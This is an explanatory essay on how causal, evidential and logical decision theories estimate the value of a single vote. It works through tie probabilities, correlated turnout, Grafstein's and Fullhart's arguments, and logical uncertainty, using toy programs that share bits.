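# Acausal control and logical uncertainty: estimating an election's outcome on the assumption of one's own choice

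## What does one voter's decision decide?

A voter deciding whether to go to the polls needs two forecasts of the election, one assuming she votes and one assuming she stays at home. The difference between the forecasts, multiplied by how much she cares who wins, is the value of her decision, which she can weigh against the hour it takes to vote. Decision theorists, who study how a rational person should choose, disagree about how to make the two forecasts. Some hold everyone else's vote fixed. Others point out that many people decide whether to vote by reasoning much like hers, so assuming she votes should change what she expects of them. They call this dependence acausal control, meaning that facts she does not physically affect, such as the turnout of strangers in another city, depend on what her decision algorithm outputs. A decision algorithm is any procedure, in a brain or a computer,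 that turns information and aims into a choice.

If we hold the other votes fixed, we get the better-known answer that one vote almost never changes the winner. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft that argues for the acausal view, starts from a close election in which Kang has 50,220 votes and Kodos has 50,833. If one more person votes for Kang, Kodos still wins by 50,833 to 50,221.

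*Politics as Charity* (Shulman 2010) gives the example of Jane, who loves imported cheese and would lose $20,000 if a ballot initiative on dairy tariffs passed. She estimates her chance of casting the deciding vote at one in a million, so an hour spent voting against the tariff is worth two cents to her. Political scientists call this the paradox of voting. An altruist can escape it by counting the stakes for everybody, which makes the stakes larger without changing the chance of deciding the election. *Politics as Charity* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who multiplied a chance of one in 100 million by a trillion dollars of public benefit and got $10,000 for a single vote.

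The rival answer starts from the thought that many people like her are deciding in the same way. One reader of Shulman's post illustrated this with two factions. Everyone in faction A concludes that a single vote is not worth the trouble and stays at home. The members of faction B believe they have a duty to vote, but only one eighth of them do, because the rest forget, watch television or stay in out of the rain. B still wins. Another reader replied that this is an ordinary conflict between what is rational for a person and what is rational for a group, and that a member of A who really wanted to win would skip voting and spend the time telephoning other people. The reply has some force, because the story shows that A would do better if all its members voted, which nobody disputed, but not whether any one member, deciding alone, has a reason to vote.

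### Three questions about the same vote

On Arbital's account, nearly everyone in the debate agrees on the general shape of the calculation:

value of voting = Σ U(o) × P(o, given that she votes)

Here o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is how good each outcome is for her, and P is the probability of each outcome. She calculates the same sum for abstaining and chooses the option with the larger total. The dispute is over what "given" means.

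Causal decision theory is the view that an option is as good as what the act itself would bring about, with everything the act does not affect held fixed. To apply it, a voter imagines the world running exactly as it did up to her choice, changes only the choice, and works out the physical consequences. If she votes, the consequence is one extra vote, unless her going to the polls prompts a neighbour to go too. Arbital describes causal decision theory as the most commonly accepted decision theory in contemporary philosophy, but objects that it has an odd implication. If Kang beats Kodos by 8,001 votes to 8,000, each of the 8,001 Kang voters swung the whole election, since a switch by any of them would have made Kodos the winner. If Kang wins by 8,003 to 8,000, nobody's vote changed anything. A causal theorist can accept this without contradiction, even though it is a strange way to share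 out credit, because she was trying to work out what each vote caused, and each of the 8,001 votes really was necessary.

Evidential decision theory is the view that an option is as good as what one should expect on learning that one had chosen it. An evidential decision theorist therefore asks what election result to expect on learning that she had voted. English uses different wording for this kind of question and for the causal kind. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is a sensible conclusion to draw from the surprising news that Oswald didn't do it. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" describes a history changed at one point, and would be true only if there had been a conspiracy.

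*Newcomb's Paradox of Voting* presents an extreme case of the evidential question. Forecasters have identified one American as the perfect bellwether for the 2020 election, and they are 99% confident that her preferred candidate will win if she votes and lose if she doesn't. An evidential theorist in her position has an enormous reason to vote, while a causal theorist considers only the effect of her single ballot. The title alludes to Newcomb's problem, in which an alien with a superb record of prediction has left $1,000 in an open box and has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if he predicted that the chooser would take the closed box alone. Causal theorists take both boxes because the contents can no longer change. Evidential theorists take only the closed box because people who do so nearly always find the million.

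Logical decision theory is a family of views on which an agent chooses as if deciding the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. A voter who follows it considers what would happen if every instance of the procedure she is using returned "vote". The family includes timeless decision theory, which adds facts about what algorithms output to an ordinary causal model. It also includes updateless and functional decision theory, on which the agent picks a whole policy for responding to information, not just a single act.

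Suppose 50,220 people will vote for Kang and 50,833 for Kodos whatever happens, and another 700 Kang supporters are reasoning exactly as our voter is. If they and our voter all decide to stay at home, Kang loses by 613 votes. If they all decide to vote, Kang wins by 50,921 to 50,833. A logical theorist therefore counts the 700 other votes as depending on our voter's decision, while a causal theorist counts only the voter's own.

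An evidential theorist also counts the 700, because her own choice is excellent evidence of theirs. The two views disagree when a correlation has some source other than shared reasoning. Arbital illustrates this with a parasite that makes people fonder of cats. An observer who sees someone pet a healthy cat should think her 10% more likely to have the infection, so on the usual reading an evidential theorist doesn't pet the cat. Causal and logical theorists do, because neither the act nor the algorithm behind it gave them the parasite. Some evidential theorists reject that reading, arguing that a person who already feels her fondness for cats learns nothing more by watching herself pet one. The same dispute arises for a voter whose good mood about her candidate suggests that his other supporters are in a good mood too.

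### Two copies of one program

The smallest case of acausal control has two exact copies of a deterministic computer program instead of an electorate. A deterministic program always does the same thing when it receives the same input. The copies are far apart and receive identical inputs. Each can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself, and each is designed to maximize only its own money. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by defecting (taking the $1,000) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate (send the million) than if both defect.

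In causal reasoning, a program's choice has no effect on p, the probability that its distant copy cooperates. The expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 for cooperating and p × $1,000,000 plus $1,000 for defecting. At p = 1%, for example, these are $10,000 and $11,000. Defecting is better by $1,000 at every value of p, so a program that reasons this way defects, its copy does too, and each ends up with $1,000.

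No program in this position can expect $10,000 from cooperating, because if it cooperates, its copy does too, and it receives the full million. Only two results are possible, a million each or a thousand each. Both evidential and logical theorists choose between those two and recommend cooperating.

A causal theorist can still say that the program should wish it had been built to cooperate, but that this is a separate question from what it should do now, when it can't affect the other room. She can add that "control" is a loaded word for what looks like correlation. The word does tend to make the case sound like magic. *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, a set of comments on an essay by Joe Carlsmith, attributes the sense of magic that Carlsmith finds in such cases to a faulty framing. Two machines run one algorithm, and its output settles what both machines do, much as the sum of 5 and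 7 settles what two pocket calculators display. On this description, the causal calculation goes wrong by varying one machine's output while holding the other's fixed. The agent must still reason about an output that the algorithm doesn't actually produce, which is a real difficulty, but it does not make $10,000 the right number.

Voters are not copies of one another. Copies that differ slightly, as when one sees a blue hat and the other a red one, will very probably still choose alike. For looser resemblances, a useful measure is the link strength between a voter and another person, which is the probability that the other person votes if she votes, minus the probability that the other person votes if she abstains. It is 1 between exact copies facing the same ballot and 0 between her and someone who decides by tossing a coin. Nearly everyone in a real electorate falls in between, where the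 theory is less developed. According to Arbital, no general method exists for building causal models that include logical facts, and it is doubtful whether the timeless version can represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

### The exchange of 2010

This gap between copies and voters came up in late 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and decision-making. Shulman had posted *Politics as Charity* there in September, restricting his calculations to causal decision theory for the time being. A commenter still objected to Jane's one chance in a million. He wrote that if voters' decisions are correlated, she casts many votes with one decision, and the chance of a single deciding vote is the wrong quantity to look at.

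Several readers thought this could not be right. One pointed out that nobody decides by asking whether some particular stranger has voted, and that many people will vote whether or not he does. He was told that other people need not know or care about him. They only need to decide for the same reasons, which can be as simple as whether to put up with bad weather. Someone else asked whether such reasons would bring out as many opponents as supporters, which depends on which voters decide alike.

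Another objection was that if a voter's decision brings out other people, it also uses up their time, so the benefits and the hours spent grow together and voting is exactly as worthwhile as before. This is about right for an altruist, who counts everyone's benefit and everyone's lost hour. A thousand linked voters multiply both by a thousand, as long as the extra votes remain few compared with the likely margin. The objection fails for Jane, who counts only her own hour and her own $20,000. Suppose her decision carried with it the 10,000 members of a cheese-lovers' club, all opposed to the tariff. Her chance of deciding the result would rise from one in a million to about one in a hundred, and her vote would be worth $200 to her instead of two cents, for the same hour of her time. A club can get the same result causally, through organising and car pools. The acausal claim is that similarity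 between voters produces some of this effect without any organising.

The discussion resumed in November in the comments on Shulman's *Probability and Politics* (2010), which estimated the chance that one extra vote swings an election and again left other decision theories for later. A commenter objected that simplicity was no excuse for assuming a theory known to fail in exactly this situation. A defender of the post compared the assumption to the frictionless planes of elementary physics, a sensible starting point for a hard problem. The critic replied that a frictionless plane gives nearly correct answers when friction is low, but he saw no such continuity between counting deciding votes and the correct analysis, whatever that might be.

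The critic's opponent then asked him how the correct analysis would work and what its parts would be, and added that the timeless answer becomes the causal one as the number of voters running "your algorithm" goes to zero. The critic admitted that he did not know how to do the analysis. He guessed that his decision made a difference of between 0.01 and 20% in a typical two-way vote, but said he had not calculated this explicitly. He accepted the point about the limit, but thought it unreasonable to assume that a voter is anywhere near it.

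He also restated the problem in a way that has held up better than his guess. As he now saw it, the task was to predict, for each decision a voter could make, what all the voters will do on the assumption that this voter actually makes it. Assuming a decision can provide a little information even about people who only loosely resemble the voter. The voter's control over other people weakens as they become less similar, but it may extend beyond those who run the same algorithm.

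The guess is hard to use because he did not say whether he meant a share of the vote or a change in the probability of winning. If he meant a change in probability, the value of Jane's vote rises from two cents to between $2 and $4,000. If he meant a share of the vote, the guess amounts to anywhere from 10,000 to 20 million votes in an electorate of 100 million.

Another commenter, in the September thread, had leaned the opposite way. He thought it plausible that the expected total number of votes would be only about one higher if he voted than if he did not. Counting deciding votes would then be a good approximation for him, whatever the result of the theoretical argument. When somebody asked how to compute the difference, the only reply was "No idea", except that the deciding vote was not the way to do it.

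The expected difference in total votes is 1, for her own ballot, plus the sum of the strengths of her links to all the other voters. With 100 million other voters, an average link of one in ten thousand adds 10,000 votes. For the total to stay close to one, the average link has to be far below one in 100 million, or positive and negative links have to cancel almost exactly. A voter can't tell by introspection whether her resemblance to a typical stranger amounts to a link of one in ten thousand or one in a billion. Both commenters were guessing at this number, and neither guess deserves much weight.

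The most practical complaint in the exchange was that nobody had said what steps to carry out. The reader who raised it asked whether people were supposed to look up the voters' source code and emulate it, average over several emulations, hire a programmer, or rent time on a supercomputer. He wanted a procedure that a patient twelve-year-old could learn and apply on paper, and he thought it fair for Shulman to keep using the ordinary method until one existed. This is a persuasive reason to use causal calculations in the meantime, but it gives no reason to think they are correct.

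Some writers on the forum use "acausal control" only for the control of one possible world from another, and call control within a single world "ambient". The broad use of the term covers both.

### The steps of the estimate

Taken as a procedure, the restated problem breaks down into six steps.

1. Model all the votes together. The voter needs a joint distribution, meaning the probabilities of whole combinations of votes, because a separate probability for each person cannot express how one vote bears on another.
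2. Treat the other voters' decisions as results she has not worked out. Part of her uncertainty about them is logical uncertainty, uncertainty about what follows from facts she already has.
3. Assume that her own output, the choice her algorithm in fact returns, is "vote", and work out what follows for everyone else. Then do the same for "abstain". She will not know which assumption is true until she has finished deciding, and one of them will turn out false.
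4. Judge which people the assumption tells her about, and how strongly, keeping supporters and opponents apart.
5. Allow for what she already knows. Polls and past turnout may have told her most of what her own choice would have told her.
6. Compare the two forecasts. The change in her side's probability of winning, times the stake, minus the cost of going, is the value of her decision. In Jane's case that change takes the place of the one in a million, and the $20,000 stays as it was.

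## A probability model of all the votes

In the simplest joint distribution for an election, every vote is an independent coin toss. Suppose a town has n voters besides our own voter, with n even, and each of them tosses a coin to choose between Kang and Kodos. People don't vote like this, but Barnett (2020) points out in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that an election model has to put sensible probabilities on the possible results and doesn't have to describe how people make up their minds.

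If the coins are fair, the chance that the n votes split evenly is

P(tie) = C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2/(πn))

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to pick which half of the voters go for Kang. With 100,000 voters this comes to about 1 in 400, and with 100 million to about 1 in 12,500. The chance is this high because independent tosses stay close to their average. Kang's total in the town typically misses 50,000 by about 158 votes, so only a few hundred results are at all likely, and a tie is the likeliest of them.

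If every coin instead has a 51% chance of landing on Kang, his expected total rises to 51,000. His actual total still typically misses that by about 158 votes, so a tie requires a miss more than six times as large. The bias multiplies the chance of a tie by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49) raised to the power n/2, which reduces it to about 1 in 200 billion for the town and about 1 in 10⁹⁰ for a million voters.

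The philosopher Jason Brennan used a biased coin of this kind in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) to argue that trying to change an election's outcome is futile. In his example there are 122,293,322 voters, as in the American presidential election of 2004, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting a candidate whose victory is worth $33 billion to the public. The expected value of one more vote for her is $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Barnett found that changing 50.5% to exactly 50% raises this figure to more than a million dollars. He also calculated that, in Brennan's example, the trailing candidate's chance of winning or tying is less than 1 in 10²⁶⁵². No forecaster would give such odds to a candidate one point behind, because forecasts often miss by more than that. The mistake is to treat a forecast of 50.5% as the known bias of every coin.

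### Letting the bias be unknown

A better model keeps the coins but makes their common bias, p, uncertain. Let f be the probability density of p, so that f is high at values of p that the forecaster thinks likely. The chance of a tie is then the coin formula averaged over all the values p might have:

P(tie) = ∫ C(n, n/2) p^(n/2) (1 − p)^(n/2) f(p) dp ≈ f(1/2)/n

The approximation can be explained as the product of two probabilities. A tie is realistic only if p lies within roughly 1/√n of one half, and the probability of that is proportional to f(1/2)/√n. If p does lie there, the probability of an exact tie is of the order of 1/√n. The product is proportional to f(1/2)/n, and the constants work out to one.

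When p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the answer is exactly 1/(n+1). We can show this by drawing n+1 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is p, and each of the others counts as a vote for Kang if it is smaller than p. Since p is equally likely to be the smallest number, the second smallest and so on up to the largest, Kang is equally likely to get any total from 0 to n.

In *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, Myatt (2015) credits the two-option result to Good and Mayer (1975) and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981), and extends it to elections with several candidates. He concludes that in a large electorate the luck of individual tosses averages out, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about p.

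Real forecasts are much tighter than "anything from 0 to 1". Suppose the forecast for the town follows a bell curve centred on 50% with a standard error of 2 points. Then f(1/2) is about 20, and the chance of a tie among 100,000 voters is about 1 in 5,000. Moving the centre to 51% lowers the chance to about 1 in 5,700. With a known bias, the same shift lowered it to 1 in 200 billion.

### The causal reading

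A causal decision theorist uses this model by holding p and the other n votes fixed and adding her own ballot. If n is even, her ballot changes the outcome when the others tie and the tie-break would have gone against her candidate, which happens in half of all ties if a fair coin breaks them. If n is odd, her ballot matters when her candidate is one vote behind, because it then creates a tie and gives her candidate a half chance of winning. Either way, voting raises her candidate's chance of winning by about f(1/2)/(2n), or 1 in 10,000 in the town with the 2-point error.

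*Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) works through a similar case, in which a candidate's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 47 and 53%. Here f(1/2) is 1/0.06, and the pivotal probability is 1/(0.12n). In an electorate of a million, a vote is worth about eight cents to a selfish voter with $10,000 at stake. But if a public-spirited voter's candidate would make each citizen $10 better off, and a third of the population votes, her vote is worth $250 to the public. This value doesn't depend on the size of the country, because the number of people who benefit grows as fast as the chance of being pivotal shrinks.

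Estimates for American presidential elections combine two probabilities, because the winner is whoever carries enough states. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probability that a state's electoral votes would be necessary for victory by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. They used state forecasts available a week before the 2008 election. The result was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to decide the election, and the average for all American voters was 1 in 60 million.

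Gelman (2016) repeated the exercise with Pierre-Antoine Kremp, who had built an open-source forecast of that year's election. The chance that one vote would decide the election was 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado and 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. For New Hampshire, Kremp multiplies a 4% chance that the state's electoral votes would be necessary to win by a 1 in 40,000 chance that the state would then be tied.

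*The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) estimated that a vote in Pennsylvania had a 1 in 3 million chance of deciding the election, and a typical swing-state vote 1 in 6 million. Neyman was answering people who noticed that fewer than 100,000 votes had settled recent elections and inferred that each vote had a 1 in 100,000 chance of settling the next one. That inference assumes the result will be close, but a voter has to average over all the margins that are still possible. A week before the election, with the race still close and Pennsylvania still the state most likely to decide it, Neyman's estimate had risen to about 1 in a million.

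Readers of Gelman's figures objected that courts and recount officials would decide any election that came down to one vote. Gelman replied that one vote can trigger the recount. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a candidate's chance of being declared the winner rises gradually from 0 to 1 as her margin goes from 5,000 votes behind to 5,000 ahead. Each vote in that range adds a little to her chance, and the additions sum to 1. If the margins in the range are about equally likely, the expected effect of a vote is the same as with a sharp threshold.

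A commenter raised a harder objection, that cheating might push close results away from a tie and leave a dip in the distribution at that point. Gelman thought that allowing for fraud and similar disruptions might lower a chance of 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million. He assumed that such disruptions are rare, which was the point in dispute, but the commenter was also guessing that the dip existed.

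### Safe seats

Barnett looks for a minimum probability of a tie that does not depend on the details of a forecast. He assumes that an exact tie is at least as likely as any particular result in which the leading candidate does worse than tie. He also assumes that if the leader fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that she comes within ten points of her opponent. The second assumption is cautious, since Barnett counted 12 candidates who lost American Senate races from 2010 to 2018 after leading in the polls, and 11 of them came within ten points.

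If there are a million other voters, the trailing candidate has a 10% chance of winning, and at least half of upsets are narrow, then there is at least a 5% chance that the leader gets between 45 and 50% of the vote. That range contains 50,000 possible totals, and a tie is at least as likely as any of the others, so the probability of a tie is at least 5% divided by 50,000, or one in a million. In general, for an electorate of N people and an upset probability of u, the chance of a tie is at least 10u/N. Without the assumption about narrow upsets, u is spread over every total on the losing side, and the lower bound is 2u/N. If the chance of a tie were only 1/N, a vote in Brennan's example would be worth $134.92 to the public.

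This settles the question for competitive elections, but the minimum falls as u falls. Fullhart (2024), in *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, considers New Jersey in 2020, where *The Economist* expected Joe Biden to get between 56 and 64% of the vote and gave him well over a 99% chance of carrying the state. Barnett's minimum there is less than a tenth of 1/N, and Fullhart notes that Barnett does not discuss safe states. The electoral college further weakens the causal voter's case, since if New Jersey were tied, the Democrats would probably have already lost the country. Gelman's 2016 figures put the chance of a decisive vote in the least competitive states at 1 in a billion or below.

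Figures that small depend heavily on the shape of the forecast. If we centre the town's bell curve on 60% and keep the 2-point error, the chance of a tie is 1 in 1.3 billion. Kremp used a T distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. With the same centre and scale, that distribution gives about 1 in 750,000. The two curves are hard to tell apart using polling data, because they differ mainly in how often they allow for very large errors. Gelman defended estimates around 1 in a million but conceded that those around 1 in a billion are speculative. A causal voter in a safe seat can therefore be sure that her chance is well below that of a voter in a swing seat, but not by how much. Brennan (2021), in *Why Swing State Voting is Not (Usually) Effective Altruism*, argues that even in swing states a vote is usually not an effective way of doing good.

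### The evidential reading

The unknown bias also makes the votes correlated. They are independent given p, but while p is unknown, each vote is evidence about p and so about all the other votes. Myatt makes the same point but still develops a causal theory of turnout, so the two schools agree that the correlation exists and disagree about what to do with it.

To apply the model to turnout, let heads mean going to the polls and tails mean staying at home. Then p is the underlying turnout rate, and our voter's own decision is one more toss of a coin with the same unknown bias. Let m be the mean of p and Var(p) its variance, the square of the forecast error. Before she learns anything about her own decision, another person's chance of voting is m. The chance that both of them vote is the average of p², which equals m² + Var(p). Dividing by m, the chance that she votes, gives

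P(other votes, given that I vote) = m + Var(p)/m

The chance that the other person votes while she abstains is the average of p(1 − p), which equals m(1 − m) − Var(p). Dividing by 1 − m gives

P(other votes, given that I abstain) = m − Var(p)/(1 − m)

Link strength is the difference between the two:

link strength = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

This is also the ordinary correlation coefficient between any two people's decisions. It is 0 when p is known exactly. It reaches 1 only when p is certain to be either 0 or 1, so that everybody does the same thing, as exact copies would. It can't be negative, because a variance can't be negative.

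Suppose a forecaster expects half of 100,000 people to vote, with a standard error of 2 points. The variance is 0.02² = 0.0004, and dividing by 0.25 gives a link strength of 0.0016. Each of the others then has a 50.08% chance of voting if our voter goes to the polls and a 49.92% chance if she stays at home. She should expect 50,080 other voters if she goes and 49,920 if she doesn't, a difference of 160.

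The next table shows how uncertainty about p affects the two readings. In the column for ties, p is Kang's share of the vote among 100,000 voters. In the last two columns, p is the turnout rate among 100,000 people.

| Uncertainty about p, centred on 50% | Chance of a tie | Link strength | Expected extra voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Error of 1 point | 1 in 2,500 | 0.0004 | 40 |
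| Error of 2 points | 1 in 5,000 | 0.0016 | 160 |
| Error of 4 points | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0064 | 640 |
| Anything from 0 to 100% equally likely | 1 in 100,001 | 0.33 | about 33,000 |

In an even race, a smaller forecast error means a higher chance of a tie and weaker links. Doubling the error halves the chance of a tie and makes the links four times as strong.

The chance of a tie is inversely proportional to the size of the electorate, n, while link strength does not depend on n. With 100 million people and the same 2-point error, the voter should expect 160,000 extra voters. The number of extra voters grows with n, which makes up for the shrinking effect of each vote. On the evidential reading, even a purely selfish voter can therefore have a reason to vote in a very large election.

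In 2010, one of the forum's commenters guessed that his voting would raise the expected total by only about one. The formula can be used to check this guess. With 100 million people and turnout near one half, the links between people would have to be so small that someone could forecast the underlying turnout rate with an error of less than 0.005 of a percentage point, or 5,000 people. Nobody can forecast turnout that well. An error of half a point would be very good, and it corresponds to a link of 1 in 10,000. So if the model applies to him, his guess was far too low.

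### When the formula applies

Whether it applies to him depends on exchangeability. Voters are exchangeable for someone if swapping any two of them would leave her beliefs unchanged. Myatt notes that this is weaker than independence. Bruno de Finetti proved that if a sequence of yes-or-no decisions is exchangeable and could be extended indefinitely, beliefs about it have exactly the form used here, an unknown p followed by independent tosses. A voter can therefore use the model as long as she regards the people concerned as interchangeable, even if she doesn't believe that coin tosses decide their votes.

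She also has to regard herself as one of them, which is much harder to accept. The formula describes someone who knows no more about her own reasons than about a stranger's, and anything more she knows can weaken the link between her choice and other people's. A woman who has voted in every election for thirty years learns almost nothing about other people's turnout from deciding to vote again, and neither does a man who is voting because his sister is on the ballot. Polls and records of past turnout can also weaken the link, by reducing Var(p).

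A causal theorist can treat herself as a sample of the electorate, as Myatt's model shows. A supporter of the less popular candidate takes her own preference as evidence that the candidate is a little more popular than the other side believes. She therefore thinks a tie more likely than her opponents do, and is more willing to vote. If voting is equally burdensome for everyone and everyone has the same stake in the result, this extra turnout exactly cancels the favourite's expected lead. In one of Myatt's examples, a town of 100,000 has 75,000 eligible voters, and a poll puts the leader's support between 57 and 62%. If each eligible voter is willing to vote for a 1 in 2,500 chance of changing the result, more than half vote.

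All of this is causal reasoning. Such a voter's preference is already fixed when she decides, and it gives her the same evidence about the electorate whether she votes or abstains. The evidential theorist also counts, in favour of voting, the evidence about others that the decision itself would give her.

### Grafstein's theory of turnout

The political scientist Robert Grafstein built a theory of turnout on this second reading in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 1991. Wikisum's *Grafstein*, an archived summary by anonymous graduate students, describes his opening analogy. Someone who wants to intercept a colleague on the way to work, and has nearly the same preferences, can ask himself which route he would take from the colleague's house and wait along it. In the same way, a member of a political group who has much in common with the others can treat his own turnout as a sign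 of theirs. The group is large enough to affect the result, so the expected value of voting, given that he votes, is higher than the expected value of abstaining, given that he abstains. Most of the article is a formal proof that people who reason like this reach an equilibrium with turnout near the levels observed in real elections.

The theory is attractive because it answers the paradox of voting without appealing to altruism or a sense of duty. Fullhart describes it as an account of why people vote, which is a separate question from whether they should. The explanation works only if people reason this way, at least roughly. A match with observed turnout is weak evidence that they do, because Myatt's causal model also produces substantial turnout.

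Wikisum's student critic objects that the analogy fails for a person who acts against his inclinations. If he forces himself to take a route he dislikes, he has no reason to expect his colleague to switch routes as well. Likewise, someone who would rather stay at home, and who votes only to get good news about his group, should not expect the group to follow. Grafstein anticipated something like this when he wrote that "acting out of character cannot be the agent's expected, rational behavior", but the critic thinks this concession undermines the theory, because the argument requires an abstainer to become a voter.

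In terms of the model, the objection is that the voter already knows his inclination, which provides most of the evidence about p. Overriding it adds evidence only if other people are overriding theirs for similar reasons. Grafstein's argument is therefore strongest for someone whose inclinations are evenly balanced and who decides by deliberating, as many others are doing. It is weakest for a committed abstainer who has just read about evidential decision theory, because hardly anyone else is in his position.

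### Fullhart's argument from correlated voters

Fullhart uses the same reading to argue that people can be morally obliged to vote. He starts from David Lewis's observation that a prisoner's dilemma between two similar people is a version of Newcomb's problem. If a player gets $1,000 for betraying the other and $1,000,000 if the other stays silent, an evidential theorist should stay silent if the chance that both choose alike is above 50.05%. That corresponds to a link strength of 0.001, the ratio of the two sums. The link of 0.0016 between strangers in the turnout example would be enough.

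Fullhart considers an election in which one candidate is much better than the other and a voter would have to miss a couple of hours of work to vote. He thinks that, on causal grounds, she should abstain if she lives in a safe state such as New Jersey. But the factors that influence her also influence people like her elsewhere, including in swing states. The better candidate may therefore be significantly more likely to win given that she votes, even though her ballot changes nothing. In a swing state, she has this evidential reason to vote in addition to the small chance of being pivotal. The evidential argument therefore applies to many voters whom Barnett's argument does not cover.

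As evidence that voters are correlated, Fullhart cites the large differences in party support between demographic groups and research finding that people tend to vote as others in their group do. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because link strength depends on Var(p), or how far the group's turnout might still depart from what our voter expects, and demographic averages do not measure that. If she knows that 80% of the people in her group support the Democrats and that 70% of them vote, the group is quite homogeneous, but that homogeneity is already part of m, so she learns nothing new about it from her own decision.

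His psychological evidence comes closer. People who behave in a certain way tend to think the behaviour is more common than others do, partly because they generalise from their own case. Experiments have also found that people estimate a group's responses more accurately after being asked how they would respond themselves. The model predicts this for someone who is unsure of p. The experiments show that a person's own response can be evidence about the group, but not how strong that evidence is a week before a national election.

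Extra voters also do not by themselves change who wins. Suppose the 100,000 people in the turnout example are 50,000 supporters of Kang and 50,000 supporters of Kodos, all sharing the same p. Our voter's decision to vote then brings an expected 80 extra votes for each side, so the expected margin changes only by her own ballot. Fullhart replies that whatever draws one side's supporters to the polls is unlikely to draw exactly as many from the other. His conclusion requires only some imbalance, but how much the argument matters depends on the size of that imbalance.

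A logical decision theorist would want to divide the variance differently, by its source. Part of the uncertainty about turnout comes from illnesses and passing moods, which make people's decisions similar without any shared reasoning. Another part comes from uncertainty about what people will conclude when they reason about whether to vote. If this second part alone would produce an error of 1 point, independent of the rest, it accounts for a quarter of the variance in the 2-point forecast, so she would count 40 of the 160 extra voters.

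## Why other voters' decisions call for logical uncertainty

A voter who knew how each of the other voters reasons, and everything each of them knows, could still be unsure what they will conclude about voting, because she would have to work out where their reasoning leads. This kind of uncertainty is called logical. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish it from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program we know. If the program's input depends on a coin toss that we didn't see, our uncertainty about the output is empirical, and we can't resolve it without finding out how the coin landed. If the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we may be unsure of the output only because we haven't done the calculation, which we could do without observing anything.

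A forecast of an election involves both kinds. The argument that acausal control depends on the logical kind has five steps.

1. Each voter's decision is the output of a computation, which her brain carries out on her inputs: what she has read, how she feels, how far away the polling station is.
2. Imagine a reasoner who knows all these computations and inputs, and also every consequence of what she knows. She knows how everybody will vote, so for her each vote has probability 0 or 1.
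3. Two votes are dependent for her only if learning about one would change the probability of the other. She has nothing left to learn about either, so she finds no dependence between any two votes.
4. Now take away her knowledge of the consequences, so that she knows the computations and inputs but hasn't run anything. The votes can again have probabilities between 0 and 1, and they can again be dependent.
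5. Any dependence that remains once the facts are known must therefore come from her probabilities for computations she hasn't run.

If the reasoner in step 2 is herself a voter, she can't make both of the forecasts she needs. She knows whether she will vote. If she will, abstaining has probability zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that this happens to any deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of its situation.

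Step 1 can hold even if people are not deterministic, because we can treat the result of each chance event in a decision as one more input. Chance events that affect only one person create no dependence between people.

This conclusion concerns only the dependence that remains once all the empirical facts are known, and most of the dependence in a real election could still be empirical. The conclusion also doesn't refute causal decision theory, because a causal theorist can be logically uncertain about every vote in the country and still hold those votes fixed, whatever they are, when she compares voting with staying at home.

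### Programs that share some of their work

A small example shows how much dependence unfinished computations can produce. Program A computes three bits, each of which is 1 if a particular remote digit of π is even and 0 if it is odd. A returns 1, meaning "vote", if at least two of its bits are 1, and otherwise returns 0, meaning "abstain". Program B applies the same rule to three bits, some of which it may share with A. Both are constant programs, meaning they take no inputs and their code alone determines what they return. We know the code but haven't calculated any of the digits, so we give each bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1 and treat different bits as independent.

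Suppose A and B have two bits in common. Four of the eight equally likely combinations of A's bits make A return 1. In two of these four, both shared bits are 1, so B returns 1. In the other two, the shared bits disagree and B's remaining bit determines its output, so B has a 1/2 chance of returning 1. Given that A returns 1, the probability that B also returns 1 is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

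If the programs have only one bit in common, that bit is 1 in three of the four combinations. B returns 1 with probability 3/4 when the shared bit is 1 and 1/4 when it is 0, so the answer is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8.

| Bits in common | Chance that B returns 1 if A returns 1 | Chance that B returns 1 if A returns 0 | Link strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
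| One | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The table supports the 2010 critic's suggestion about control over people who only partly resemble the voter. Two different programs that share one bit agree only five times in eight, but the link between them is still 1/4. Links can also be negative, unlike those in the coin-toss model. If B uses the opposite of the shared bit, as a supporter of the other candidate might when a consideration favours A's side, the link becomes −1/4.

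People are less reliable than programs, but this makes only a modest difference. If someone who reasons like B, with two bits in common, one time in ten does the opposite of what he concluded, his link to A falls from 1/2 to 0.4.

B's code doesn't mention A, and someone can run B without knowing that A exists. The dependence lies in what someone who has run neither program should believe about them. On LessWrong, a defender of this kind of control gave the extreme example of a program that runs every possible program on every possible input and records all the steps. It is short, takes no input and can produce only one record. He thought a mathematician still controls part of that record by choosing her breakfast, because one of the programs being run describes her making that choice. Another reader agreed that the record and the breakfast depend on a common computation, but thought the word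 "controls" was misleading, because the mathematician is a particular person in the physical world.

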